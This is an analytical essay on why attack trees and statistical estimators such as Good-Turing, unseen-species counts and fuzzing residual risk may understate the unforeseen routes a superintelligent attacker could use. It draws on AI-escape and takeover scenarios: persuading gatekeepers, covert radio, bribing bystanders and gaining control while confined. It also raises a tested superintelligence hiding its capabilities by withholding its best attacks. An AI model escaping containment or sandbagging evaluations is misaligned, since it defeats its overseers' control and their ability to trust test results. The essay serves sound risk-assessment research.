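Some estimates of catastrophic risk include an explicit entry for the unforeseen. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about 1 in 6. He put unforeseen risks from human activity at about 1 in 30, and AI that does not share human goals at 1 in 10. Ord offered these figures as rough personal judgments. They imply a completeness factor of roughly 80%, much higher than for any new rocket except Delta. But the entry for unforeseen risks covers only kinds of catastrophe that nobody has foreseen, so the 1 in 10 has to include any unforeseen ways for AI to cause one.

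*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for the AI case, in which the top event is a superintelligence gaining a decisive advantage over humanity and using it to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen, including that somebody builds an AI able to improve itself and that attempts to contain it fail. For completeness, Barrett and Baum included branches for "other seed AI", "other novel design" and "other failure" of attempts to give the AI safe goals. Where they could not tell whether a gate should be AND or OR, they marked it with a question mark. They assigned no probabilities to the nodes because they considered the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

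The catch-all branches mostly concern what people might build and how their safety measures might fail. Where the AI itself is the attacker, the tree has only one box, for the superintelligence escaping containment. Barrett and Baum mention several ways it could escape, such as persuading a human gatekeeper or reaching the outside world in a way its designers had not anticipated. Anyone who assigns a probability to that box is judging a packed category, and the experiments on car faults and diagnoses suggest that people tend to underrate such categories.

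More recent models contain numbers, but not for the unlisted routes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate the damage criminals could do with help from language models. Murray and colleagues break each attack into steps, ask experts for the probability of each step, and combine alternative paths with the OR rule. Models of this type normally have a "leak" term, which is the probability that the outcome happens through some path outside the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important and do not claim to have included every path, but they set the term to zero for simplicity.

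They make some allowance for the problem. Splitting a step into finer ones means naming particular paths and inevitably missing some, so they leave a step whole when an expert's overall judgment seems safer. They also admit that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that have been common in the past, but they think this may be justified over 12 months, when entirely new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. This is plausible for criminal gangs, whose methods change gradually. They give no figure for total risk, which is needed to work backwards to P_U.

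*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving "ample buffer" for risks that nobody has foreseen, but does not specify its size. It estimates risks in broad bands instead of exact probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible events. It proposes repeated rounds in which people write new catastrophe scenarios and then estimate the probability and losses for each. This should shrink the unlisted part, but each round produces a finite list that may still omit some scenarios.

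*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the state of the field. The discussion suggested that many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. Jackson and colleagues want methods for measuring coverage, so that a modeller can say whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central figure or an upper bound. They find that coverage is partial even in cybersecurity. It is harder still to achieve for loss of control over AI, because there are no historical cases to compare.

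### No track record for a superintelligence

Everett and Dezfuli did not expect the lack of a P_T to be much of an obstacle. They observed that most engineered systems evolve from earlier ones, so experts usually have some sense of how often a new one will fail. They added that a person with no belief about how often a system will fail has no grounds for even suspecting unknown causes.

The first part of this fails for a superintelligent attacker, because nobody has ever defended anything against one. The closest available cases are attacks by people, such as the three losses among 20 companies in the signing-key example. A superintelligence might find routes that no human thief found, and it would probably also do better on the listed ones, so neither P_T nor P_K applies to it.

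An analyst can still guess P_T and put it into the formula. If P_K stays at 0.059, which is generous to the company, a P_T of 0.2 gives a P_U of 0.15, 0.5 gives 0.47, and 0.9 gives 0.89. The tree has almost no influence on the result, which is only slightly lower than the probability the analyst assigned to superintelligence succeeding before drawing the tree.

An analyst can have good grounds for thinking that a list of attack routes is incomplete without knowing how incomplete it is. Competent engineers missed or underrated most of the early risk in the Shuttle and the first Soyuz rockets, even though they had designed the machinery themselves. An analyst with no P_T should therefore conclude that P_U is unknown, not that it is small.

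The historical ratios might at least serve as a minimum. The argument would be that most of the early risk came from causes that don't search for weak points, such as a piece of foam hitting a wing, and an attacker that does search should do more damage. Wisakanto and colleagues make the related point that AI systems, unlike most hardware, can discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody knew about.

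This is a reason to worry, but it does not establish a minimum. Rockets in the 1950s and 1960s were new and built in a hurry, while the target of an attack may be old and simple, more like Delta than Soyuz. The ratios also include known causes whose risk people underestimated. An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, whereas a flaw can cause an accident without anyone finding it, so the ratios could easily be too high for a weak attacker. They are too low for a strong attacker, by an amount that depends on how much more it can find, and the accident data provide no information about that.

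The accident data also come from programs that could continue after a failure. Molniya and Soyuz rockets flew more than a thousand times, and their engineers could correct the causes of one failure before the next launch. A company can likewise replace a stolen key and guard the new one better. If the goal at the top of the tree is for a superintelligence to escape human control permanently, defenders may not have the equivalent of 40 flights over which to halve the risk.

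## Estimating the residual branch from the rate of new discoveries

A company with no record of past losses may still have records of searches for attacks, such as attempts by hired testers to break in or runs of tools that try millions of inputs against a single program. If the search keeps finding new kinds of attack, many probably remain, and if it has found nothing new for a long time, the easy ones have probably been found. Statisticians have formulas for this, which they developed to study ciphers and butterfly species long before anyone applied them to software.

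### Attacks seen exactly once

Suppose the signing-key company has testers attack a copy of its systems 1,000 times, and sorts the sessions by type of attack. Most types come up again and again, but 12 come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, gives the probability that the next session will use a type nobody has used yet:

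types seen once / number of sessions = 12 / 1,000 = 0.012.

Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. It is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared.

The number of types seen only once can be used to estimate the chance that the next session will be of a new type. Suppose we remove one session from the record and check whether its type appears among the other 999. For 12 of the 1,000 sessions it does not, so each of those would have counted as a discovery if it had come last. The next session should therefore have about a 12 in 1,000 chance of being a new type. This estimate requires no assumption about how many types exist or how common they are, only that the next session comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

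If the company counts only sessions in which the testers got the key, and its tree lists every type they used, then 0.012 is roughly the share of successful attacks that take an unlisted route. The tree's completeness factor is then about 99%, compared with 20% for the early Space Shuttle. But if the sessions include failures, 0.012 is only the chance of trying an unseen type in one session, and an attacker can have many sessions. Over 50 sessions, an attacker similar to the testers would try at least one unseen type with probability 1 − 0.988^50, or about 45%.

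### Program behaviours as species

Ecologists use the same estimator for insects in rainforests. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, an automated way of testing software. A fuzzer feeds a program random or randomly altered inputs, often more than a thousand a second, and records any that cause a crash. Böhme treats each input as a captured animal whose species is the behaviour the input triggers, such as the path it takes through the program's code.

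In one case, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, which many browsers and servers use to read images. It found no crashes.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

The last row also gives an upper bound on the risk from undiscovered flaws. An input that crashes the program counts as its own species, and no input has crashed it yet, so all such species are still unseen. Their combined probability therefore cannot exceed the missing mass. After 24 hours, the probability that the next input exposes a flaw is at most about 0.8 in a million.

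Estimating the residual branch from the rate of new discoveries is better than guesswork. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme recalls meeting a company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company's researchers decided when to stop mostly from experience.

But the bound covers a single input. AFL tried about 61 million inputs in the second 12 hours. At 0.8 new paths per million inputs, another 12 hours could bring up to about 47 new paths, any of which might crash the program. So the bound doesn't rule out an attacker finding a flaw by running the same fuzzer for another half day.

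The bound also holds only within the fuzzer's search space, the set of inputs it can generate. Böhme compares this to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. If a flaw in a phone app appears only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, the estimate leaves the flaw out. It also leaves out flaws that the fuzzer triggers but fails to recognise, as might happen when an input gives the user extra privileges without causing a crash. Finally, the mathematics assumes that the chance of triggering each behaviour stays roughly constant throughout the search.

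### Which attackers the estimate covers

In the same paper on assurance, Böhme says that the assessor can estimate the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, but only if the attacker's resources and fuzzer are no better than roughly the assessor's own. This is the method's most important limit for a tree meant to cover a superintelligence.

An attacker with a better method samples from a different distribution. Suppose the chip that stores the signing key has a flaw that the company's testers would find once in a million sessions. They will almost certainly miss it in 1,000 sessions, but it adds only one millionth to their missing mass. If a more capable attacker would find it once in ten sessions, this flaw alone makes that attacker's chance of using an unseen type at least 0.1, which is at least eight times the testers' figure of 0.012.

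The testers' record would look the same whether or not the chip had the flaw. The company can guess how much more often a better attacker would use the types in the record, but it cannot adjust the frequency of a type that is missing from it. So 0.012 may be a good estimate for the testers, but it sets no limit on P_U for a more skilled attacker.

### How far a record can be extrapolated

An attacker who searches in the same way as the testers, only for longer, is easier to deal with. The classic example is a butterfly collection, which Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu describe in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015). In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet came back from two years of trapping in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher's answer was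 later improved by Good and Toulmin, whose formula alternately adds and subtracts the counts:

118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … + 6 = 75.

More generally, let t be the new effort divided by the old, and let Φ1, Φ2 and so on be the numbers of kinds seen once, twice and so on. Then

expected new kinds = tΦ1 − t²Φ2 + t³Φ3 − …

This works well if the new search is at most as long as the old one. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that in this range no other estimator can cut the worst-case error by more than half.

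Beyond that point, the powers of t dominate the estimate. If Corbet had planned four more years instead of two (t = 2), the estimate from his table, which runs up to species caught 15 times, would have been 8,388 new species. Leaving out the table's last column would have changed it to minus 188,220.

Orlitsky and his co-authors stabilized the formula by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, so that most of the errors cancel. They proved that this gives reliable predictions for t up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size, and that no estimator can do better for every distribution. *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) notes that other researchers reached the same range by a different approach.

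The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so from 1,000 sessions the company can predict discoveries over roughly the next 7,000, give or take a constant factor. With a million sessions, the multiple would only double, to about 14. To predict what an attacker would find by searching a million times longer than the testers did, the company would need a number of sessions whose natural logarithm is around a million, which is a number with more than 400,000 digits.

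The record is compatible with the attacker finding either a great deal or almost nothing. The limit applies to analysts who know nothing about how rare the unseen kinds are, and those who know the general pattern can predict further ahead.

### The exponential cost of new flaws

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, looked for such a pattern in almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of computing time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time, but to keep finding new ones at a steady rate, it needs exponentially more machines.

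Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs after running 25,000 machines for a month. It then switches to 100 times as many machines, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines, 100 times as many again, finds at most five more. A million is 100 × 100 × 100, so an attacker with a million times Google's resources would find at most about 15.

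The reason is that some flaws are far rarer than others. A flaw triggered by one input in a thousand will turn up after about a thousand inputs, while one triggered by one input in a billion will take about a billion. If flaws are spread evenly across these orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effort uncovers about the same number of new flaws. The law fails if only one flaw is left, or if all the remaining flaws are equally rare. In those cases, doubling the effort roughly doubles the chance of finding a flaw, until that chance becomes high.

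A factor of a million also goes well beyond the data. Böhme and Falk treated long runs as short runs on many machines, and their counts of new vulnerabilities extend to at most 256 times the starting effort. In one program, libxml2, code coverage unexpectedly began to rise faster partway through.

Even if the law holds over the whole range, it is less reassuring than it sounds. Fifteen bugs for a millionfold increase in effort is a poor result for a company that wants to fix its software, but a thief may need only one. At five bugs per hundredfold increase, an attacker finds another bug with each 2.5-fold increase in effort. The exponential growth in effort limits how many flaws an attacker finds, but P_U depends on whether the attacker finds any usable flaw at all.

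The law also assumes that everybody uses the same fuzzer. Many file formats begin with a fixed code, and programs reject any file without it. A fuzzer that guesses a four-byte code at random succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Someone who reads the format's documentation gets it right the first time, which helps them reach a flaw behind that check more than a millionfold increase in computing power would.

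Security researchers made a similar point when Böhme and Falk asked for their reactions. One said that better ways of altering inputs can cut the cost of finding a bug by orders of magnitude, and gave the example of fuzzers that know the grammar of the inputs a program expects. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with mathematical models. In its projections, a simple fuzzer stops finding new vulnerabilities after a few months, while discoveries continue after ten years in three other scenarios. More computing power is worth buying only while the fuzzer is "creative" enough to keep finding vulnerabilities.

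An attacker who searches differently can therefore start again on a new discovery curve. The defender cannot use either the logarithmic limit or the exponential growth in search effort to predict where that curve begins.

### Can anyone count the remaining vulnerabilities?

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that such statistics reveal much about what remains to be found, even by an ordinary attacker. An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. Spring argues that this method fails for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because the method requires statistical independence, which a program's outputs lack.

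Spring also thinks that the supply of vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and Spring argues that a procedure for finding every vulnerable state would have to do that. Real computers are finite, but the number of possible states of a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than eight billion digits. He concludes that defenders should always expect another vulnerability and should concentrate on patching quickly and building systems that can withstand a break-in.

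The theoretical part of this argument is not enough to prove Spring's claim. A program can be free of flaws even if no procedure can check every program. And even infinitely many flaws can have a small total probability. Suppose an attacker finds one flaw once in 1,000 sessions, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on forever. These probabilities add up to only 1 in 500. P_U could therefore be small for a given attacker even if Spring is right that there is always another vulnerability.

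His argument about counting is better supported. A common formula estimates the number of unseen kinds by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. For the libjpeg-turbo run, the formula gives an estimated total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. The 12-hour estimate looks too high.

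His point about telling vulnerabilities apart also affects the signing-key example. If the testers trick an employee into revealing a password once by email and once by telephone, the company could record one type of attack seen twice or two types seen once each. Sorting the sessions more finely tends to raise the estimate. The company would do best to sort them by the branches of its tree, since the question is how often an attack falls outside those branches, but the people who drew the tree will still have to make some arbitrary decisions.

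In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Rushby objected that programs, unlike bridges, cannot be tested at just a few critical points. Physical systems behave continuously, but a program may work on one input and fail on the next. Böhme replies that the newer statistics treat inputs as random draws, so they do not need similar inputs to behave similarly.

The problem of independence is partly fixable. Lee and Böhme (2025) address a version of this objection in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, though they don't present their work as a reply to Spring. One run of a program can reach many new pieces of code at once. In their example, the hundredth run enters a long, rarely visited part of the program, and the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that by 100 runs gives 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that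 contain at least one such piece. Three runs do, so the estimate is 0.03.

In tests on eight real programs, their median error was a fifth of the older method's. The older method's estimates were generally too high, and a tester who used them to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much time.

### Searches that learn

Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it, so the chance of triggering a particular flaw rises during the search. This can make a statistical forecast too low, as Böhme's data on libjpeg-turbo show. The forecast made after one minute was that the fuzzer would have covered 71.5% of the code by the tenth minute, and it covered 70.5%. The forecast made after ten minutes was 71.7% by the fifteenth, and it covered 83.3%.

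Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers that learn. Bringing the risk down to the intended level might take orders of magnitude more fuzzing time than the estimates suggest. The paper proposed two new classes of estimator to correct for this.

Lee and Böhme report an error in the opposite direction, but the two findings are compatible because counting many pieces of code from a single run pushes the estimate up, while ignoring the fuzzer's learning pushes it down. Lee and Böhme's estimator also did better than the older one on fuzzers that learn, with up to ten times less error. But Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues say that learning still prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer can ultimately reach.

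Human testers learn too, and so can AI systems. If the company's testers used what they discovered in session 100 to plan session 900, the figure of 0.012 may be too low even for the same testers.

The newer estimators can correct for learning because it leaves traces in the record of the search, but they can't correct for a different attacker's ideas, which leave none. The most direct remedy is to run the tests with the most capable attacker available, human or AI, and calculate the missing mass from that attacker's sessions. The result would cover attackers up to roughly that level. There is no superintelligence to test, and if one existed and agreed to be tested, it could make the estimate look reassuring by withholding its best attacks.

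## Why a more capable attacker gives the unlisted routes more weight

No company can hire a superintelligence to test its defences, but it can estimate how P_U should change as attackers improve. An attacker needs only one route that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find every route, and a large budget helps with this less than one might expect.

### One bug a year

The security researcher Ross Anderson illustrated this with a hypothetical example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Suppose Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the Windows source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing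 a year.

With a million bugs to find, one turns up about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Brian finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take Brian 100 million hours, but the argument holds with either set of figures.) By the time Brian finds Paddy's bug, Paddy will have found others. Anderson adds that Microsoft will by then be ignoring Brian's reports because there are so many.

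Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers, which is still a hundredth of Brian's effort.

The argument depends on different testers finding different bugs. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* gives some support for this. It reports a model of the market in software flaws, which Katie Moussouris was about to present, where the bugs found by attackers and defenders overlapped by 9% in young software and by 0.8% in mature products. Those figures come from a time when people did most of the searching.

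### A simple model of the residual branch

The same reasoning can be applied to the signing key. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let λ be the average number of viable routes to the key that are missing from the tree. The actual number is uncertain, and the model gives it a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counting things that occur independently of one another. Let q be the probability that a particular attacker finds a given route and carries it out. The number of unlisted routes that work for this attacker then has a Poisson distribution with average λq, and the chance that there are none is e^(−λq). So

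P_U = 1 − e^(−λq).

This formula applies to Paddy. About 990,000 bugs remain after Brian's work, and Paddy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding each of them in a year, so his chance of having at least one usable bug by the end of the year is 62.8%. If Brian had done no work, it would have been 63.2%.

| Average number of viable unlisted routes (λ) | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
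| 20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.86 | Almost 1 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

While λq is small, P_U rises in proportion to q. With an average of 20 viable unlisted routes, raising q from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the attacker's chance of success from 2% to 86%. As q approaches 1, P_U approaches the probability that any viable unlisted route exists, so for a strong enough attacker it depends almost entirely on the company. With an average of half a route, even an attacker who finds and exploits everything succeeds only 39% of the time, because in the other 61% of cases there is nothing to find.

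Two companies with the same average number of unlisted routes can face very different risks from a capable attacker. Suppose one company has about 20 unlisted routes, and another has an even chance of having none or about 40, which also averages 20. An attacker with q = 0.001 succeeds against either company about 2% of the time, so nobody could tell the two apart by their experience with ordinary thieves. But an attacker with q = 0.1 succeeds 86% of the time against the first and only 49% against the second.

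The model also gives every route the same q, but real routes range from easy to nearly impossible. If q varied between routes, P_U would rise more gradually as the attacker improved.

### Why the listed routes gain less

A more capable attacker will also do better on the listed routes, but probably by less than on the unlisted ones. The company has already worked on the listed routes. For example, it has a second login check because somebody thought of stolen passwords. Being good at discovering routes also doesn't help with one that any competent thief already knows about, such as bribery.

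The probability q is the chance of finding a route times the chance of then carrying it out. Suppose an ordinary thief finds a given unlisted route one time in 100 and then succeeds one time in ten, so q is 0.001. A much better attacker finds it half the time and then succeeds one time in five, so q is 0.1, which is 100 times as high. On the listed routes, only the improvement in carrying out attacks counts, so the probability on each branch only doubles.

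| | Ordinary thief | Better attacker |
|---|---|---|
| P_K | 0.059 | 0.116 |
| P_U, with λ = 20 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| P_T | 0.078 | 0.88 |
| Completeness factor | 76% | 13% |

The same tree covers three quarters of the risk from the thief and about an eighth of the risk from the better attacker, although nothing at the company has changed.

This result depends on the attacker getting better at discovery. If AI only makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, P_K and P_U will rise roughly together while both are small, and the completeness factor will hardly change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, AI had until then mainly accelerated or scaled up existing methods of attack.

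The weight of the unlisted routes also depends on how narrow the branches are. The company's tree includes breaking into the server "through a software flaw", which covers flaws that nobody has discovered yet. An attacker who discovers one will get in through a listed branch, so P_K will jump. P_T is the same however the analyst classifies the attack. The breadth of the branches determines whether the error is in the 0.03 on the server branch or in the omission of other branches.

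### Expecting to lose without foreseeing the moves

Writers on superintelligence reach a similar conclusion without counting routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about its dangers, argues that we can't predict exactly what an agent smarter than us will do, because if we could, we would be that smart ourselves. He calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell told Vinge that no one could write it.

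*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict all its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of its moves better than the moves themselves.

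The article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you should expect to do far better against RandomBlue, because a move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder when RandomBlue makes it but probably has a purpose you missed when Deep Blue does.

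The attacker in an attack tree is a little like RandomBlue, since it can do only what the analyst thought of, with the probabilities the analyst chose. An analyst can therefore reasonably believe that a superintelligence would get the signing key, even if the analyst can't name the branch it would use. The analyst's inability to explain how it would get the key is only weak evidence that it would fail.

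But people had reasons to expect Deep Blue to win. Chess programs had a long record against human players, and the rules of chess give both sides a real chance at the start. We have no such record for a superintelligence attacking a company, and no rules guarantee it a real chance. Even a world champion cannot checkmate anyone with only a king left. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to expect a high q, but we can't work out λ from it.

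Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* accepts a version of this limit. If a domain is simple and closed enough, people may already know the best way to play, as in tic-tac-toe, where even a flawless opponent can't beat someone who has learned the basics. But the article adds that every game takes place in the real world, which is much more complicated. An AI playing tic-tac-toe might use some of its transistors as a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Similarly, an attack tree could list every attack on a sealed computer and still omit attacks that involve a bystander.

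Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't foresee all the strategies it might use. This is usually because the agent is smarter than we are, but an AI less competent than people overall can also surprise them if it searches options that humans find hard to explore. So an attacker's q on a particular route depends on how it searches as well as how clever it is.

Arbital describes a stronger form of uncontainability, in which the agent knows facts that we don't and uses them in strategies that we wouldn't recognise as successful. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of running river water over its surfaces, but not of building an air conditioner. Even if they had seen a sketch of one, they would not have recognised that it would work, because they didn't know the physics behind it.

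This would defeat the usual way of completing a tree, which is to show it to more people. Analysts who were given a superintelligence's plan for stealing the key might study it and conclude that it was not an attack.

The number of such plans probably depends on the domain. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, so there could be ways of persuading an employee that nobody would recognise as dangerous. Chemistry leaves less room for surprises, because we know enough about it to say that no attacker, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

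### Paths that are alternatives to one another

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that there are several possible paths to an AI catastrophe, each of which could be enough by itself, so blocking one of them does not control the AI. This replies to an objection critics sometimes make, that a catastrophe would require the AI to escape, become powerful, and do so too quickly for anyone to stop it, with each extra condition making the catastrophe less likely.

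He gives four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Someone might discover how to run a general intelligence on computers that are already far more powerful than it needs. Machines might design faster machines. An AI might design a smarter AI, which then designs an even smarter one. Or people might gradually hand over the economy to machines because they are cheaper and make fewer mistakes.

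A later summary, Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), applies the same reasoning to how an AI might get free. It could escape by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness. Its developers could deliberately release it, for profit or because they trusted it. It might even gain control while still confined, if its advice to a company had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. In an attack tree, all of these routes would sit under an OR node. A tree that included only escape would give a low probability if the AI was well confined, even if its owners were about to release it.

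The summary also lists the abilities that could make an AI dangerous: biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation and "something else". The last is a residual branch with no number, like the boxes labelled "Other" on the fraud examiners' tree.

Many alternative paths can still add up to a small total risk, because they may share a condition. Suppose every path requires an AI willing to act against people, which has a probability of 0.1. If there are three independent paths and each then succeeds half the time, the total is 0.1 × 0.875, or about 0.088. Adding more paths can never raise it above 0.1. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk, in which several conditions must all hold, with Nate Soares's, in which any one of several is enough. It describes both as simplifications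 and says a real disaster can involve a mixture of the two. An attack tree can represent the mixture, but only if the analyst puts the shared conditions above the OR node.

### Obstacles that nobody drew

Analysts forget obstacles as well as routes. The employee who takes the bribe may need a colleague's approval, or the stolen password may have expired. If each listed route to the signing key has one unforeseen obstacle that the attacker gets past half the time, the three probabilities fall to 0.01, 0.005 and 0.015, and P_K falls from 0.059 to about 0.030.

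For an ordinary thief, the effects of leaving out routes and leaving out obstacles can roughly cancel. With P_K at 0.030 and P_U at 0.02, P_T is 0.049, slightly less than the tree's original answer. Someone who uses attack trees to assess the risk from ordinary thieves could therefore find them reasonably accurate, or even too pessimistic.

An attacker who can work around most surprises might pass the same hurdles 95% of the time. P_K for the better attacker in the table would then fall only from 0.116 to 0.110. As attackers improve, forgotten obstacles matter less and forgotten routes matter more, so the errors from omitting them stop cancelling.

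Unlisted routes also have hurdles, which the model includes in q, the chance of finding and carrying out a route. An analyst guessing at q may forget them. If the right value for the better attacker is 0.05 instead of 0.1, P_U is 0.63 instead of 0.86. P_U falls by less than half because an attacker with several routes can fail on one and succeed on another. But if the first failure alerts the company and it shuts everything down, the attacker gets only one attempt, and a hurdle that halves the chance of carrying out a route also halves the attacker's chance of success.

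Some obstacles are no easier for a more capable attacker. If the company replaces its signing key the day before the theft, a superintelligence that could not have known about the replacement would get a useless key, just as any other thief would. A superintelligence that had studied the company only through documents would presumably meet several such surprises. How much they hindered it would depend on how many it could discover beforehand, and on whether it could delay the theft until it had.

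### When defenders have the same AI

Defenders can use AI to search for unlisted routes too, and every route they close lowers λ. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the optimistic case. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 vulnerabilities it had found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert effort to find a single bug, while defenders lacked the resources to find them all. That advantage shrinks if AI makes every bug easy to find. Mozilla concludes that the number of defects is limited and that defenders will soon be able to find every one.

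Mozilla also rejects the idea that future AI will reveal kinds of vulnerability that people can't understand. It had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it designs Firefox in modules so that people can reason about the code. This is a fair argument against such vulnerabilities existing in a browser, but the evidence is limited because the 271 bugs would not include any that were too subtle for Mythos Preview to find.

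Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what happens when both sides search harder. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If each side independently finds a share q of the flaws, the attacker can use a share q(1 − q) of them. For the signing key, if the attacker can carry out every route it finds and the company closes every route it finds, the average number of usable routes is λq(1 − q). With λ at 20, P_U is as follows:

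| Share of routes each side finds | P_U |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.83 |
| 99% | 0.18 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 |

Better search helps the attacker at first, because the attacker finds routes the defender has missed. It later helps the defender, who misses fewer of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. A wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice a wall along half of it, because the enemy can go through any gap. In the case at the bottom of the table, the company would have to find about 99.7% of the routes to get P_U below 0.05.

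It could manage with less if both sides tended to find the same routes, as they might if they used the same AI. If each side finds half the routes, but the company finds 95% of those the attacker finds, P_U falls from 0.99 to 0.39. Anderson's argument is much weaker here, since it depends on Paddy and Brian finding different bugs.

Some kinds of progress may keep both sides in the middle of the table. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, concluded in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* that tools that only speed up the search for vulnerabilities help defenders, who can exhaust the supply of vulnerabilities, perhaps before they release the software. More creative tools may do more harm than good, because the supply lasts longer.

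The calculation also assumes that no new routes appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than developers introduce them. Mozilla worries that as AI writes more code, people may no longer be able to understand programs, and bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that any fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities, but also cites Andrew Lohn's forecast that AI will leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones.

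Finding a flaw lowers λ only once somebody fixes it. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided that they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla controls its own browser and could put its whole team on the problem, but many other projects depend on a few volunteers. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives companies and open-source developers access to Mythos to search for flaws in critical software. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings by November, 217 of them marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings and 15 of the fixes had been added since September.

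The record understates how many flaws have been repaired, though. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the record covers only the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects, and leaves out those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Still, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the scarce resource is now the capacity to check reports, write patches and release them.

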